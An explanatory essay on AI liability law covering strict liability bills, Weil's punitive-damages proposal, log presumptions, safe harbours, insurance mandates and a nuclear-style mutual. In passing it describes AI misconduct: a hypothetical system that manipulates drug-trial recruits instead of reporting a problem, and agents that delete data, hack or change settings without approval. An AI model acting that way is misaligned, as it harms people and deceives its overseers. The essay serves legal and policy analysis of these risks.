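American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, that remain risky even when people take care. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) would apply this doctrine to advanced AI because some of its risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports a narrower proposal from Ohm, who would make developers and deployers strictly liable for death or serious physical injury connected with an AI cyber incident. For other losses from an agent's cyberattack, he suggests letting victims sue under the federal hacking law.

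The most detailed proposal is a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The summary in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) limits strict liability to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must include at least one of the following, in a single event or over any 12 months:

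- more than 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The claimant would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. All the frontier developers behind the model would be jointly liable, and would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Deployers, universities and end users would be exempt, and contracts that require them to indemnify a frontier developer would be void.

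These thresholds exclude the PocketOS deletion and the cold-store accident, which existing law would still cover. But because the bill adds up losses over 12 months, it could apply if one faulty model cost 1,000 businesses $1 million each. The claimants would need provenance records showing that they had all used the same model, and would have to persuade a court that lost data is property damage.

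Smaller accidents need a different rule. A bill introduced in Rhode Island's Senate in 2025 proposed to make developers strictly liable to people other than the user when a model did something that would be negligent or intentionally wrongful if a human did it. The bill resembles Ayres and Balkin's approach, except that the developer pays instead of the deployer.

Critics fear that rules like these will help large companies and discourage open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two earlier bills from Senator Josh Hawley would set back American AI and the economy. In a draft statute, Ball says that state and local rules on model design and release especially burden startups and open-source developers. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a company that releases weights liable for five years for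 foreseeable catastrophic harm from any modified version. A company cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, and may never learn how those people use them.

Weil replies that liability slows development only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This argument works well for a company that sells access to its model, but less well for an open developer, which gives most of the benefit away but would pay for all the harm. Yet exempting open models would leave victims to sue whoever misused the model, who may have no money. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, which compares advocates of AI liability to earlier tort reformers, grants that the advocates have a point and questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risk.

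### Charging for the catastrophe that nearly happened

Strict liability cannot deter a catastrophe after which nobody could pay damages or no working court could award them. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes. He proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) awarded when a smaller accident reveals it.

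In one example, an AI system struggles to recruit people for a drug trial. Instead of reporting the problem, it manipulates some of them into taking part, and they suffer terrible side effects. The developer would compensate them and also pay for the risk that a system willing to manipulate people might have caused a far worse disaster. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

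Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million a year. The developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion.

| | Warnings 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe | Warnings 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a warning | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Punitive damages needed per warning | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
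| Most the developer can pay | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Developer's expected payment per year | $10 million | $100,000 |

The developer expects to pay for the whole risk in the first case but only 1% of it in the second. Weil accepts this limit. He thinks that if warnings turn out to be rare, government may have to approve AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

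Developers might also learn to prevent the warnings without reducing the danger, for example by training a model to avoid small deceptions that people are likely to notice. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes this but answers that the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the risk of small accidents and the catastrophic risk move together. The award should be large if a safeguard that halves the number of small accidents also halves the catastrophic risk, and small if it leaves the catastrophic risk almost unchanged. A jury would need expert evidence on this, and Weil acknowledges that researchers still have to develop the methods.

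The Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be lawful, so a $2 million injury would normally support at most about $18 million in punitive damages, far below $10 billion. In 2007 the Court barred the use of punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Most states also reserve these damages for malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement, which a statute could do, but a statute could not change the constitutional limit.

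Weil's proposal would also give developers a strong reason to conceal near misses. A developer facing a $10 billion award over a $2 million injury would gladly pay the victim $50 million for a confidential settlement. The proposal therefore needs compulsory incident reporting to work. Some near misses would not lead to a lawsuit because nobody suffered a loss worth suing over.

Damages also work badly when harm is spread thinly or has a long chain of causes. Weil says nobody could sue over AI-driven election interference. The Institute for Law & AI adds the case of a laboratory whose release helps competitors catch up and leads other companies to rush. A court could not reasonably make that laboratory pay for an accident at one of those companies.

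### Presumptions for missing logs

A much smaller reform would address the reason some companies keep poor records. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended that producers build logging into new technology where the information is typically essential and logging is proportionate. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume the fact the log should have established unless the defendant disproved it. The EU's product liability directive adopts part of this idea through its presumptions.

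In the cold-store case, when the agent builder's liability was capped, keeping a log raised the supermarket chain's expected loss from $1.2 million to $1.54 million. Keeping a log would instead lower the chain's expected loss if a presumption raised the supplier's chance of winning without the log from 50% to more than 64%. At 90%, the chain would expect to lose $2.16 million without the log, and keeping one would reduce that by $620,000.

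A small business might lose a case because of a software fault it did not understand, so the presumption should cover only the fact that the missing entry would have shown. If the log has no approval field, the court could presume that nobody approved the temperature change, but the supplier would still have to prove that the change spoiled the food. Legislators would also have to list the fields a log needs. Otherwise, careful companies would not know what to record, and claimants would find something missing from every log.

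### Safe harbours for certified firms

A safe harbour protects a company from some claims if it meets a recognized standard. Since 2018, Ohio has offered one in data breach lawsuits to businesses that follow an accepted cybersecurity framework. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed legal protection in injury cases for AI developers certified by private bodies. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers who disclose how their models work from many claims over professionals' use of their products.

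Supporters of a safe harbour want companies to know in advance what the law requires. A safe harbour could also make a developer with few assets more careful. In the care model, a developer with $20 million spends nothing on safeguards, and the chance of a $100 million accident is 10%. If $1 million of safeguards earned it full protection from liability, it would spend the money to avoid $2 million in expected damages, and the chance of an accident would fall to 6.1%.

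The same certificate would make a richer developer less careful. A company that could pay the full $100 million would spend $3.22 million on safeguards under ordinary liability but only $1 million under the safe harbour, raising the chance of an accident from 2% to 6.1%. Victims would also lose their compensation.

A better version would treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut by showing, for example, that the developer had changed the model or ignored a known fault. The developer would have some certainty and still have reason to act on new information. It would have to keep its test results and the exact version that was certified, because the certificate proves little about later versions.

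### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with a minimum that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Victims of a company that couldn't pay a judgment could then collect at least the minimum.

Trout warns against a broad insurance mandate with low limits and few restrictions. Car insurance shows the danger of low limits, since many American states require as little as $25,000 of cover for one injured person. Trout prefers a narrow mandate that requires the leading developers to buy high-limit cover for catastrophes, because the victims may not be customers who could take their business elsewhere. He would also bar developers from meeting the mandate through pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns and that cover only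 that company, because the risk would stay inside the company.

Trout's design makes sense if the main goal is to prevent catastrophes. It would not help a car rental business with a claim against PocketOS, because PocketOS is far too small for the mandate to cover. A separate requirement for deployers that give agents access to other people's data or equipment would help such a business more, even if it improved safety only slightly.

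Any insurance mandate depends on insurers being willing to sell the coverage. Many exclude AI losses, so a strict requirement could amount to a ban, particularly for new companies. A legislature could start with limits that insurers already offer and raise them gradually, or help create an insurer for risks that nobody else will cover.

### The nuclear model

The American nuclear insurance system is one possible model for such an insurer. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident. Today each operator buys $500 million of liability insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. The Act caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any further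 loss.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). NEIL covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of outages, while a separate pool covers claims by the public. NEIL requires members to belong to an industry body that inspects plants and shares lessons from accidents. Each member has a reason to want strict inspections because it helps pay for the others' mistakes.

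Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mutual for frontier AI developers. If five developers each promised $10 billion, they could cover a $50 billion catastrophe. Trout and colleagues consider losses above roughly that amount all but uninsurable in private markets. The mutual could add to this money by issuing catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster occurs.

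With only five members, though, a mutual of AI developers would spread losses less widely than nuclear operators, who can share them over more than 90 reactors, and a single attack or common design fault might affect all five. A mutual that set safety rules could also exclude a new competitor or demand safeguards that only its founders could afford. Open membership and an outside regulator would reduce this danger. The mutual might also need some protection from antitrust law to share safety information, and Hawley told the September hearing that he opposes an antitrust exemption for AI companies.

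Weil thinks the liability cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for deterring catastrophes, because a developer has no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap. Regulators can tell a nuclear operator how to run a plant safely, but Weil argues that nobody can yet write equivalent rules for frontier AI. But a mutual doesn't need a cap. Its members could share the first $50 billion of a loss and remain liable for the rest, although a loss that large might bankrupt the company responsible.

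Above that level, only governments have enough money. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew their cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism and construction projects stalled, so Congress agreed to share very large terrorism losses with insurers. A similar promise for AI would make developers less careful if they expected taxpayers to rescue them, so they should pay for it in advance, paying less if they have better safeguards.

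European governments already divide nuclear losses in this way. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes layers of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from several governments together. It also warns that a similar scheme for AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an incident. Investigators can measure a release of radiation, but they would find it harder to trace thousands of losses to one faulty model.

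### Bills in Congress and the states

Congress has bills and drafts based on several of these ideas, but none had become law by late October 2026. Weil (2026) called for three changes at that time in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | Main test | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | Developers | Defective design, missing warning, broken promise or unreasonable danger | Introduced in 2025 |
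| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators | Hacking by an agent, plus fault | Introduced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm to others, even if the developer took care | Draft, October 2026 |
| Blackburn draft | Developers and deployers | Negligence, strict liability or warranty | Draft, 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would let both individuals and government lawyers sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Hawley–Murphy bill would create both criminal and civil liability. 葉 describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and did not put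 reasonable safeguards in place. The bill might not have covered the PocketOS deletion, because the agent used a valid token.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It goes well beyond Hawley and Murphy's bill because developers could not use reasonable care as a defence. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks on the day Trahan released her proposal, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

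Another bill, S. 5051, concerns records. It would have NIST identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and actions, and for granting and revoking a user's consent. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for an agent's mistakes among the questions the bill raises. The standards could still help decide cases under any of the other proposals.

Republicans are divided over new liability. At the September hearing Hawley compared AI agents to other products whose makers are held responsible for reckless design, while most of his Republican colleagues on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". The phrase implies that the commitments cannot be enforced directly, but a claimant could cite them as evidence of what a careful developer does.

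Congress may also limit what states can do. Insurance Journal reported that a draft released in June by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would stop states from regulating how companies develop models but let them regulate how people use AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would combine new liability with limits on state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. Whether such a law preserves ordinary state claims matters most to someone harmed by an agent. Ball's draft statute expressly keeps the common law. A federal law that removed ordinary state claims without replacing them would defeat the administration's plan to rely on existing liability.

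State legislators are also considering new rights to sue. In January, *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026) advised insurers to follow those bills because they could create new kinds of claim.

### Britain and Brazil

In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of product liability law, which dates from 1987 and is unclear about whether software is a product. Changing the definition to include software could help consumers injured by an agent, but businesses with purely financial losses would still depend on contract and negligence.

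Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The bill mostly relies on existing civil and consumer law, but would have judges shift the burden of proof to the defendant when the way an AI system works makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove a claim. A company with a complete log could meet that burden more easily, so the bill would encourage companies to keep good records without requiring a particular kind of log.
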